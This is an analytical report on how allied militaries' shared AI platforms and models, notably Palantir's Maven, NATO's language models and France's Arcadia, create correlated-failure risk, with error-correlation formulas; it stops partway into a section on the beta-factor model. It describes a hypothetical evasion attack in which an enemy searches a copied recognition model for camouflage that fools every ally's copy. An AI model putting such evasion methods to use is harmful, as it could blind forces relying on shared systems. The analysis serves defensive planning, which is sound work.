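# Correlated failure risk when allied militaries share AI systems

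## Why shared software can fail everywhere at once

Allied armed forces increasingly run the same artificial intelligence (AI) products, and products from different companies can be built on the same few large models. For example, the United States, NATO and some allies all use the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and supports targeting and planning. Sharing saves money and helps forces work together, but it also creates a risk of correlated failure, in which systems fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. Security researchers call a population of systems a monoculture when the systems are so alike that one fault or attack can affect most of them. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of genetically identical potatoes.

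Suppose five allies all run the same vehicle-recognition model on their drones. The model is good, and each army has tested it. The enemy gets hold of a copy, tries thousands of paint schemes against it, and finds one that makes the model label a tank as a civilian lorry. Once the enemy paints its tanks this way, all five armies miss them on the same day, in every sector, even though the enemy had to search for the pattern only once. An officer at coalition headquarters makes the problem worse by taking five matching national reports of lorries as confirmation. With five unrelated models, the pattern might have fooled only one or two, and the conflicting reports would have given the officer a reason to look again. That assumes the five models really differ, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

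### A dead server, a shared flaw and a chain reaction

Discussions of this risk tend to run together three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

A single point of failure is one component that everything else needs. *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), a guide from CMS, the US agency for public health insurance, lists hardware, software, vendors and services as things that can be one. If the five armies sent their drone pictures to one data centre and it lost power, all five would lose vehicle recognition, even though the model still worked. A second data centre running the same model would solve the problem.

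A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems from one shared cause, such as the paint pattern. Here the second data centre is useless because its copy of the model makes the same mistake. Nuclear engineers have worked this idea out in detail because reactors depend on backup equipment. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), a common-cause failure requires both a root cause to which each component is susceptible and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it. In one of its examples, two pressure relief valves failed to open because someone had set their opening pressure too high. In the invented case, the root cause is a blind spot in the model, and the coupling factor is the decision to install that model five times. The report adds, importantly for allied AI, that work on root causes makes each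 component more reliable but does not necessarily reduce the fraction of failures that several components share.

In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. The same nuclear report describes a valve on a pump's suction line that fails to open. The pump starts without enough flow and is damaged, so it stays broken even after the valve is repaired. In a military cascade, one ally's model could put a false contact into a shared picture, and other allies' planning software could then move forces to meet it. This can happen between very different systems if one acts on another's output. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2025) describes how a misclassification inside one AI system could spread across sensor networks and command chains before a human has time to intervene. The remedy is a check between systems, which neither spare servers nor different models provide.

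Real incidents mix these types. A computer worm is a cascade, but it spreads easily from one machine to the next only because they share the same vulnerability, which is a common cause. The terms are also used loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "single points of failure" for faults in one model that spread to every application built on it, though engineers would call many of these common-cause failures. This does little harm until someone proposes a backup copy as the solution, since the copy would have the same fault.

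### What allies can share

Two armies can share software at several layers, and a flaw reaches different victims depending on where it sits.

- The interface standard is the agreed format or protocol through which systems exchange data. A flaw in the standard itself reaches every product that implements it, whoever made the product. If an allied message format had no field for a model's confidence, every army's guesses would arrive looking like facts. A bug in one company's implementation, on the other hand, starts with that company's customers.
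- The platform is the product in which staff view data and make plans. A flaw in it reaches every force that runs it, whichever models each force has plugged in.
- The base model is a large general model that others adapt for their own uses. A flaw in it can reach products from competing vendors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which concerns groups of AI agents running on language models, puts the monoculture risk highest where all the agents use the same base model, because they then share biases and ways of processing information and can fail at the same moment on the same input.
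- Training data can carry a flaw into models that have no code or parameters in common. If the allies pool their imagery and the pool contains no pictures of a new enemy vehicle, every model trained on it starts out ignorant of that vehicle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points to the large overlap in the data behind today's base models, and to the growing use of one model's output to train another.
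- The update channel is the route by which a maker sends out new versions. A bad update reaches every machine that accepts it, including machines that worked perfectly a minute earlier. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers and grounded airlines.

Two defence ministries can buy from rival companies and believe they have diversified when both products use the same base model, which is hard to see from outside. Even models developed separately may share weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that such models seem to process information in similar ways.

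### Interoperability without commonality

Interoperability is the ability of different forces' systems to exchange and use each other's data. Commonality is the use of the same product, model or component by several forces. NATO's *Interoperability* (2023) says that interoperability "does not necessarily require common military equipment," although much of the case for buying the same AI rests on the need for interoperability. Equipment does have to connect, communicate and exchange data with other equipment. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, describes NATO standardisation in its own *Interoperability* as a series of levels, from compatibility through interoperability and interchangeability to commonality. Allies are not obliged to reach commonality. NATO's logistics handbook (1997) calls for materiel at whichever of these levels the forces require, and leaves the implementation of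 standards to each nation.

Ammunition is an example of this. Allied forces fought the Second World War with incompatible weapons and rounds, which hampered resupply and increased casualties, according to European Security & Defence's *The NATO ammunition interchangeability challenge in the land domain* (2026). NATO committees responded in the 1950s by working towards common calibres. A common calibre standardises the round but still allows guns of different makes. The AI equivalent would be an agreed format for reporting a vehicle's type, position and time of sighting, along with the model's confidence, with each ally using its own model to produce the reports.

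Budgets, however, favour buying a single shared product. NATO lists less duplication and the pooling of resources among the benefits of interoperability, and a joint purchase of one product achieves both. A single product also needs only one training course and one support contract. The Pentagon's arms-sales agency, DSCA, describes standardisation as adopting common, compatible or interchangeable equipment "on the broadest possible basis". Common equipment is therefore one of several acceptable options, and often the cheapest.

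Urgency can also lead allies to buy the same software. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future ways of fighting, expects operations at a speed that "leaves little room for disconnected systems or unclear procedures." Its approach is Federated Mission Networking, a framework for quickly joining the networks of NATO, allied and partner forces while keeping national systems separate. But an army that has to connect to its neighbour on a short deadline may find it faster to buy the system its neighbour already has.

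Disagreement between national systems adds to the pressure to share software. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* describes a scenario in which two members train their own models on separate imagery, using different labelling conventions, and send conflicting reports to one NATO commander. The speaker in that article wanted common rules for training, documenting and evaluating models. Using one common model would also end the contradictions, but it would remove a useful sign that something is wrong.

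A buyer that adopts the common product bears only part of the risk it adds. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of popular software the "monoculture penalty" and gave two reasons for it: common products are more attractive targets, and infections spread faster when most neighbouring machines run the same software. The first reason applies to military AI with little change. When a sixth ally adopts the vehicle model, searching for a paint pattern that fools it becomes more worthwhile, which raises the risk for the five armies already using it. A ministry comparing bids has little reason to consider that risk to others.

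### From desktop computers to weapon systems

Concern about shared software predates military AI. *CyberInsecurity*, by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), criticized the dominance of Microsoft, whose Windows system made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper argued that duplicate equipment, such as a backup generator, protects well against random faults but does little against an attack that can reach every duplicate. Only having different kinds of equipment helps against such an attack. The paper cited the Nimda and Slammer worms, which spread quickly across Windows machines because their next targets were so predictable.

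Geer and colleagues also explained how interoperability can lead to everyone using the same software without anyone deciding that they should. Microsoft did not publish stable interfaces for exchanging Office documents, so anyone who wanted to exchange them had to buy Office. Similarly, if a military platform used private data formats, allies would have to adopt it to exchange data with its users. The proposed remedy was to cap any operating system at 50% of the installed base in a government or critical industry, and to have governments require interoperability through open standards so that different systems could still work together. Geer and colleagues gave no calculation for the 50% cap, and one exploit could still take down half of a government's machines under it. Their publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, although the association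 stated that the authors had reached their views independently.

Allied AI platforms run on networked computers, and a worm could spread through them much as Slammer did. Recognition models can fail together even when nothing spreads between them. A tank painted to fool one copy of a model also fools its duplicates, so running extra copies gives no protection against it.

The US Air Force planned to buy only desktop computers that ran virtually identical software. In October 2007, the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider gathered experts to assess the security risk of this plan. The experts asked which attacks software diversity stops, and sorted attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit. Schneider (2008) reported the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*.

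Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a machine's settings. A monoculture helps defend against them because experts can carefully design one locked-down configuration, whereas a varied fleet will almost certainly include a machine with a bad setting. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes them worse because every machine has the same error. Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit its trusted access to others. Diversity can make these attacks easier because an intruder who needs only one way in can choose among many different weaknesses.

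The experts recommended that the Air Force go ahead with the standard desktop and add artificial diversity, for example by randomising where each copy of a program keeps things in memory. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, likewise called a monoculture with automated diversity a very sensible defence. According to the workshop materials, the participants had no data on how common each type of attack was, so their support for the standard desktop rested on a belief that configuration errors dominated. Randomisation works only with some probability, and when it works it tends to turn a takeover into a crash, which is still a poor result for command and control. The participants also warned that a successful standard is itself a kind of monoculture. Open interfaces reduce the need for identical products, but an attack that exploits what the interface is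 defined to do would work however varied the products behind it are.

The paint pattern is closest to a technology attack, because it exploits an error inside the model. Memory randomisation would not help. It scrambles a program's internal layout without changing what the program computes, so each scrambled copy of the model would still output "lorry". An AI version of artificial diversity would have to change the model's answers on hostile inputs without making them less accurate on ordinary ones, which is much harder. Trust attacks carry over more directly. If five allies accept each other's contact reports without checking, an intruder can deceive all of them by breaching the one with the weakest security, and different national systems give the intruder more places to try.

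Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) applied the argument to AI models in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. Good models are slow and complicated to build, so few exist for any given task. Often only one is considered the best for a set of data, and buyers converge on it. An adversary can often download the same public model and search for inputs that it gets wrong. A military can adapt the model through transfer learning (further training on a smaller, related dataset), but this changes only a small part of the network, so Feldman and colleagues expected the weaknesses to survive. They called this lack of diversity "a predictable single point of failure", which engineers call a common-cause failure.

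Feldman and colleagues proposed developing diverse models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly, so that a captured system would soon lose its value to the enemy. They thought commercial and academic developers were unlikely to do this, because success in those fields depends on raw performance, and they accepted that models developed in secure settings would cost more. They did not test any of these ideas experimentally. Their claim that flaws survive adaptation was a reasonable expectation in 2019, based on how transfer learning works and on earlier research into inputs that fool image classifiers.

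Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new vulnerabilities "in kind", though it leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. She urges the alliance to integrate AI across its digital backbone. If she is right about the vulnerabilities, the older debate over desktop software, including the arguments for uniformity, becomes more relevant to allied planners.

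### The case for guarding one system well

The best-known version of that defence came from Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he revisited the argument against monoculture and found it too simple. He wrote that one system "locked down by experts" is far more secure than two systems run by administrators who know each of them less well. Variety also takes money and expertise, and a small amount of it adds little protection. Potatoes in South America survive blights because farmers there grow hundreds of varieties, far more variety than two operating systems provide.

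Dave Aucsmith made the point about cost earlier, in his exchange with Geer in *Monoculture* (2003). An airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them. The comparison is fair for peacetime budgets, but an airline with a grounded fleet loses money, while a coalition that loses its vehicle recognition during a battle may have no chance to recover.

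The reply is a strong one for allied AI, because five armies that share one model can pool their test data and their best engineers, and a correction found by one reaches all of them. A small ally that insists on its own model may end up with a worse one. Geer himself later granted in ACM Queue that there are advantages both to making all computers alike and to making them all different.

Schneier also observed that copies of the same software differ more in use than they appear to. The Storm worm infected only one to ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because the machines sat behind different firewalls and had different patches and settings. This point applies poorly to a recognition model, because a firewall can't protect it from being fooled by a painted pattern. Different cameras, altitudes and viewing angles might stop the pattern from working against some of the five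 armies, but an enemy with a copy of the model can test the pattern under those conditions too.

His other objection was that a varied network is less secure because an attacker can target its weakest component. That is true of an intruder who needs only one way in. But an enemy who wants to hide a tank division from the whole coalition has to fool every army, and if the armies use five different models, that could take up to five separate searches for a pattern that fools them. The value of variety therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal, and a coalition has to expect both kinds of attack.

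Guarding one system well makes its failures rarer, and if they become rare enough, a shared model can be safer than five mediocre ones. But it does not reduce the number of armies affected when a failure occurs. It also works best against flaws that defenders find first and then fix. The Slammer worm spread six months after a patch for the flaw it exploited had been released. Geer warned in the 2003 exchange that skilled attackers would wait for the right moment while amateurs drew attention. An enemy who had found the paint pattern would have good reason to wait too, since using it in a skirmish would give the five armies the pictures they need to retrain the model.

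## What allied militaries actually share

Allies share AI most visibly at the platform layer. The US military, NATO's headquarters and several European armed forces now use Palantir's Maven Smart System, and Poland bought it in November 2026. Less is public about the models that run inside it, though officials have named different suppliers for the American and NATO versions. Germany and France want their own platforms, but those may share suppliers with Maven.

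### Maven in NATO's headquarters

The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which supplies the alliance's computer systems, finalised a contract with Palantir for Maven on 25 March 2025, DefenseScoop reported the following month. Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, was due to use Maven's AI tools, including large language models, for intelligence, targeting and planning. Staff were due to start using it within 30 days of the announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

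NATO called this one of the fastest purchases in its history. It took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system. NATO could move quickly because Palantir already had a working product. The US Army had awarded the company a $480 million contract for a Maven prototype in 2024 and later raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

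Speed was another reason to prefer Maven to Federated Mission Networking, the alliance's usual framework for joining national networks. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke is the AI chief of Task Force Maven, the eight-person team that introduced the system at NATO. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, he said that Federated Mission Networking, which grew out of trouble connecting allied systems in Afghanistan, was still making only slow, incremental progress after a decade, while his team reached milestones within days or weeks. He also pointed to Maven's record in combat.

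NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, has said that he has yet to find anything that combines such diverse data as flexibly as Maven. Some government and military officials told Reuters that Europe has no exact equivalent in scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. These judgements about products on sale today explain why a commander who needs a system quickly would choose Maven, but they do not show that NATO's work requires a single product.

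The system spread quickly after the purchase. By March 2026 it was running at NATO's main military headquarters in Belgium and at the joint force command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. The command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, told Janes (2026) that NATO was introducing it in all its operational headquarters. On 22 June it reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability. A NATO security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so staff may use it in real missions as well as exercises. It has more than 10,000 users.

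Maven tends to replace other tools as it spreads. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military had used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Some of those systems might have produced results that differed from Maven's and so exposed its mistakes.

A country that refuses Maven for its own army can still depend on it when its troops serve under NATO command. The headquarters would use Maven to assemble its picture of the battle and would base its orders to every contingent on it. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, says his team is also connecting sensors to weapons across national lines. Lubecke wants machines to pass data directly to each other, with people stepping in only when they have to. False reports would then travel just as fast, with fewer human checks to stop a cascade.

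### The models inside Maven

The most detailed public description of NATO's version comes from slides by Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave, chief data officer at NATO's military headquarters. The slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), show data flowing in from member nations, NATO's own commands and open sources. An ontology layered over the data gives a structured description of units, places and equipment and how they relate to each other. Applications for targeting and for displaying the battlefield draw on it.

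Two of the uses she describes matter for joint failure. In one, AI helps build a list of enemy units for wargames and simulations by picking out people, places and things in raw intelligence reports and suggesting how they are connected. In the other, AI cleans up readiness data from 32 nations so a commander can see which forces are able to carry out a plan. The slide calls the result a "Single Version of the Truth".

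Suppose the cleaning step changes "available at 30 days' notice" to "available". Every planner who consults the cleaned data would then overestimate the available force by the same amount, even if all 32 nations had reported correctly. This could happen even if the nations shared no model, because they share the headquarters that processes their reports. Anyone who checked the original reports would still find the right answer.

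According to the slides, the deployed models include Mistral Small, a compact language model from the French company Mistral AI, and Llama, a family of language models from the American company Meta. The slides also name Safran AI, a French maker of image-analysis software. NATO's own announcement names Mistral and Meta as examples and says that the platform supports any AI model and that more will follow. Neither document gives version numbers or explains which model does which task.

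The American version uses other suppliers. It included Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon stopped using the company's products in a dispute over limits on military use. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, as well as models with published weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, adds that users who build applications choose their own models.

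So the two largest known users of Maven share a platform but, on the public evidence, use different language-model suppliers. An error peculiar to one of OpenAI's models would not necessarily appear in NATO's headquarters. This is the best evidence that militaries can share a platform and still use different models. That variety is easy to lose, because a platform that accepts any model can run the same one everywhere, and an administrator could make that change without a new procurement.

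Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has called it a mistake that the department was "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was not talking about joint failure, which can call for a different policy. Switching everyone to the best model as soon as it appears would address his concern, but reducing the risk of joint failure means keeping some users on another model. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. If most of them choose the same model, having many others available will do little to make their errors less correlated.

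Another drawback of NATO's choices is that an adversary can practise attacks on a close relative of the deployed model. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and Mistral has done the same for several versions of Mistral Small, which lets NATO run them on its own servers but also lets adversaries download them. How useful the practice would be depends on the version NATO uses and any further training it has given the model, and the slides and the announcement cover neither.

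Even less is known about image recognition, the part of the system that a paint pattern would fool. Gustave's slides list only one image-analysis company, Safran AI, and do not show whether NATO also received recognition models developed for the US military. If it did, the two versions of Maven could both fail to recognize the same enemy vehicles, even if they use entirely different language models.

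New applications add some variety to NATO's Maven, but they can draw on the same data and ontology. If the ontology merges two enemy battalions into one, even well-made applications could all display a single battalion. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom have connected their products to Maven, and the alliance's technology accelerator selected ten more prototypes from 425 submissions. David expects hundreds of people in the alliance to be building software on the platform by the end of 2026.

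### Poland, Britain and other national buyers

Poland is the clearest case of an ally adopting the same platform for its own forces. Its cyber defence command signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million in late November 2026, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) and other outlets. *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026) reports that Poland will call the system Saturn, and *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a deployment across all the armed services.

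Poland's Saturn system will combine data from drones, satellites and radars into one live picture. Poland will control the data, encryption keys and servers, according to *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal* (Faisal, 2026). Saturn would therefore keep working if NATO's data centre burned down, but an error in how Maven's code merges radar tracks could affect both Saturn and NATO's system.

Reports of the Polish contract do not identify the language models that Saturn will use. Poland could choose the models NATO uses, those the Pentagon uses, or Polish ones.

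Britain is harder to assess because its contract is not public. The Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir a £240 million contract in December 2025 without competition. British law required the ministry to publish the contract within 90 days or state that it was withholding it for security or commercial reasons, and the ministry did neither, according to Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*. The ministry later blamed an administrative error. Outsiders can tell that Britain and NATO share a vendor, but without the contract's text they don't know how much of the software is the same.

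Ukraine has also used Maven widely against Russia, Reuters reports, so the system has faced a capable enemy more than most military AI has. That experience may have revealed flaws that Palantir could fix for every customer, but it also gave Russia several years to study how a Maven user behaves. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software but wants a European replacement within two years. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch arms procurement minister, expects to combine products from several Dutch and other European companies. He says Europe has plenty of knowledge, but it is badly fragmented.

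### Germany and France look elsewhere

Some allies have turned down Maven for their own forces. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying the system, calling it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Gray (2026) reports in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that France and Germany also worry about relying on an American company while relations with Washington are tense.

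Germany wants to start deploying its own data platform in 2027, and its shortlist does not include Palantir. One anonymous source told Reuters that the candidates would not match Maven but should deliver about 80% of what is needed within a year. That estimate suggests Berlin is willing to accept a weaker product in return for control of its data, a trade NATO's headquarters declined to make.

Helsing, a German company hoping to benefit, unveiled intelligence software called Clarity in November 2026. It says it could supply an early version within months to the German brigade stationed in Lithuania, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). The brigade would be among the German units most likely to be at the front in a war with Russia, and it would fight beside allies whose headquarters use Maven. If it used Clarity, two unrelated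 systems would cover the same ground, and staff could check one against the other.

France is developing a platform called Arcadia, which its forces have already tested in a NATO exercise. The French procurement agency plans to award at least some of the contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told the French Senate that Arcadia would meet NATO standards and serve as an interoperable alternative to Maven. France also has an older data-processing programme, Artemis.IA, built by a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos.

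German officials are wary of Arcadia too. In internal government notes obtained by Politico, they warn that adopting it would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones. The notes list Arcadia's suppliers as Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. The officials accept that Germany will have to exchange information with Arcadia, so Berlin wants a separate platform of its own that can work alongside it.

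The European Commission has not helped France make Arcadia a shared European product. According to German notes described by The Next Web, it earmarked €3.3 million for the project but then ruled that Arcadia did not qualify as a pan-European defence project. In July 2026, the French and German leaders agreed to explore a joint "digital backbone" for military data, and their declaration mentioned Arcadia alongside comparable German solutions.

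Two of Arcadia's suppliers, Mistral and Safran AI, also appear on Gustave's slide about NATO's Maven. A French headquarters using Arcadia and a NATO headquarters using Maven would have platforms from rival companies in different countries, yet both might use a Mistral model to summarise the same intercepted message. If that model got the message wrong, the two headquarters would agree and both be wrong. Mistral makes many models, though, and it is unknown whether both headquarters would use the same one.

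Germany does not depend on Maven, but it still shares other software with its allies. The Bundeswehr and parts of NATO both use SitaWare, a command system from the Danish company Systematic. NATO has been installing the headquarters version across its land command sites and declared it ready for initial use in June 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* (2025). A flaw in SitaWare could therefore affect German and NATO land headquarters at the same time. European ownership addresses concerns about depending on Washington, but it does not prevent one bug from affecting several armies. Arcadia will carry the same risk if France persuades its neighbours to adopt it, as it has begun trying to do.

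### What "no kill switch" covers

European fears of a remote shutdown grew in October 2026, after Ukraine reported new restrictions on its use of SpaceX's military satellite service. In response, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could switch off software its customers had bought. He added that customers can run Maven without Palantir's staff, and that any staff they do use would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's own country.

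Mosley has an obvious commercial interest, but NATO's account is consistent with his. David says the alliance runs Maven on its own servers, owns all its data and controls every software update. NATO's language models also fit this arrangement, because a customer can run a model with published weights without connecting to its maker.

Control over updates can protect against a faulty release like CrowdStrike's. If NATO and Poland each decide when to install a new version of Maven, one can wait to see whether it causes problems for the other, though waiting also delays security fixes. Separate control gives them no protection if both install each release on the day it comes out.

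The assurance is about access, but most of the failures in question don't involve anyone losing access. A platform that nobody can turn off can still give wrong information to everyone who uses it. A system can also degrade gradually if its updates stop. David describes Palantir's engineers as the suppliers of the software, so if Washington barred the company from sending new versions abroad, Maven would keep running with its known flaws unrepaired. An enemy could then exploit the same flaw in each country that depended on those fixes.

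### What the agreements require

Most of NATO's rules require a common interface or common principles, and leave the choice of product to each country.

NATO's standardisation agreements (STANAGs) are the most concrete of these rules. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's Maven complies with two of them, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778. STANAG 4774 sets a format for labels that show how confidential a piece of data is, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to attach those labels to the data. Any company can build a product that reads the labels. The two agreements require a common interface but do not determine which AI model reads the labelled file.

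Labels can carry restrictions on shared data across different platforms. In Lubecke's example, a country shares a commercial image on the condition that nobody uses it for targeting. A tag in the image's metadata can automatically keep it out of Maven's targeting tools. If Arcadia and Germany's future platform enforced the same tag, the condition would hold on all three platforms without shared code. The tag only protects the image if each product applies it correctly, but an error in applying it is less likely to occur in all of them if the products are different.

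Federated Mission Networking also deals with the interfaces between systems, since each country brings its own systems and connects them to the others. Buying Maven avoided part of that work, but Lubecke's team still pursues STANAGs, so the purchase has not replaced them.

Under NATO's data strategy, which its governing council approved in February 2025, data should be discoverable, accessible, reliable, regulated, interoperable, shared and secure. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, sets principles such as lawfulness, reliability and traceability, and includes the goal of making allies' AI systems interoperable. Neither strategy requires members to use a particular platform or model, so a country could comply fully with both using software that no other ally owns.

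The Maven contract is different because it does create a common platform. The alliance described its aim as "a common data-enabled warfighting capability". But the contract equips NATO's own command structure and does not bind national forces, so each country decides for itself whether to buy Maven. Germany and France refused, while Poland decided to buy it.

The plan that comes closest to requiring a common model is from AUKUS, a security partnership outside NATO between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2023, the three countries' defence ministers announced that they would deploy common AI algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. The algorithms would process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that aircraft drop into the sea to listen for submarines.

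The benefit is that the three countries together have more recordings of foreign submarines, which are scarce, than any one has alone. The risk is that a submarine that is quiet in a way the algorithm handles badly could evade all three fleets, which would also be listening from the same type of aircraft. The size of that risk depends on what "common algorithms" means. The countries' blind spots may differ if they share program code and each trains it on its own recordings, but will be largely the same if they all install one trained model. The ministers did not specify in their announcement which arrangement they meant.

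### The same purchase can produce different systems

Two armies can both own Maven but run different versions of it, with different language models, sensor feeds and alarm thresholds. To find out whether their systems would fail together, an investigator would need to know at least the exact version of each model, what further training it had received, and which instructions and data it works with. Public documents contain almost none of this information for any ally. They show that a flaw could reach several forces by a shared route, but not how many of those forces it would affect.

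Different names also don't prove that systems are independent. Mistral, for example, appears in both NATO's Maven and the plans for Arcadia. The table therefore shows where shared flaws are possible. "Not identified" means that the documents discussed above do not name a supplier.

| Country or body | Platform | Known model supplier | Layer shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO headquarters | Maven; SitaWare for land command | Mistral AI, Meta, Safran AI | Maven with the United States, Poland and Ukraine; SitaWare with Germany; interface standards with all members |
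| United States | Maven | OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia | Platform, with NATO, Poland and Ukraine |
| Poland | Maven, under the name Saturn | Not identified | Platform, with NATO, the United States and Ukraine |
| Ukraine | Maven | Not identified | Platform, with NATO, the United States and Poland |
| United Kingdom | Palantir software under an unpublished contract | Not identified | Vendor; extent of common software unknown |
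| Netherlands | Some Palantir software, with a European replacement planned | Not identified | Vendor; extent of common software unknown |
| Germany | SitaWare; national data platform planned for 2027 | Not identified | SitaWare with NATO; interface planned with Arcadia |
| France | Arcadia, in development | Mistral AI, Safran AI | Model suppliers with NATO; NATO interface standards |
| AUKUS members | P-8A aircraft and other systems | Not identified | Algorithms; whether the trained models are identical is unknown |

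## How to calculate the chance that allies fail together

The chance that two allied armies' systems will be wrong at the same time depends on how often each system is wrong and how far their mistakes overlap. An army can find its own error rate by testing its model. To find the overlap, it has to run its ally's model on the same pictures and compare the mistakes. Procurement records show which armies depend on the same supplier, but not how often their systems will be wrong together.

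### Two systems

Suppose two allied armies each use a vehicle-recognition model that mislabels 5% of vehicles. If the models' errors were independent, both would mislabel the same vehicle 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%), or one vehicle in 400. If both armies ran the same model on the same images, both would mislabel the same vehicle 5% of the time, or one in 20.

Most pairs of systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Error correlation, written r, measures how strongly two systems' errors coincide. It is 0 when the errors are independent and can be at most 1. For systems with error rates p1 and p2, the share of cases in which both are wrong is:

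joint failure rate = p1p2 + r√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The derivation scores each system 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right, so a system's average score is its error rate. The product of the two scores for a case is 1 only if both systems are wrong, so the average product is the joint failure rate. Covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which here is the joint failure rate minus p1p2. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), where p is its average. Solving for the joint failure rate gives the formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two language models accept the same false claim.

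When both error rates are 5%, the square root is 4.75%. A correlation of 0.3, which is within the range found in experiments on language models, adds about 1.4 percentage points to the 0.25% expected from independent errors. Both armies are then wrong together in about 1.7% of cases, nearly seven times as often as if their errors were independent.

Correlation between the two armies' errors changes how much an officer at headquarters should trust a second report. If the first army has mislabelled a vehicle, the chance that the second army has too is 5% with independent errors, about 34% at a correlation of 0.3, and 100% with identical systems. At 0.3, the second army would contradict about two thirds of the first army's mistakes.

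The error rates of two systems, p1 and p2, limit how often both can be wrong together but don't determine it. These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds. The joint failure rate is at most the smaller of p1 and p2, because the two systems can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. It is at least p1 + p2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one system is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. Both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 5%.

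In that example the correlation can't exceed about 0.69, even if the other system makes every mistake the better one does. A buyer who took 0.69 for a moderate overlap would be badly wrong. The lower bound matters when both systems do poorly. If a new kind of camouflage fools one model 60% of the time and another 70% of the time, both must be fooled in at least 30% of cases, however differently they work.

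The formula can also show whether using different models is worth a loss of accuracy. Suppose the second army replaces its model with a more unusual one that is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%. If the correlation was 0.3 before the change, joint failures become less likely only if it drops below about 0.18. Otherwise, the second army's model makes twice as many errors and the coalition is no safer.

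### Five allies and a shared cause

For larger groups, nuclear engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction of each component's failures, called beta, comes from causes that make every component in the group fail at once, and that the rest happen to each component independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures to a 1975 reactor safety study.

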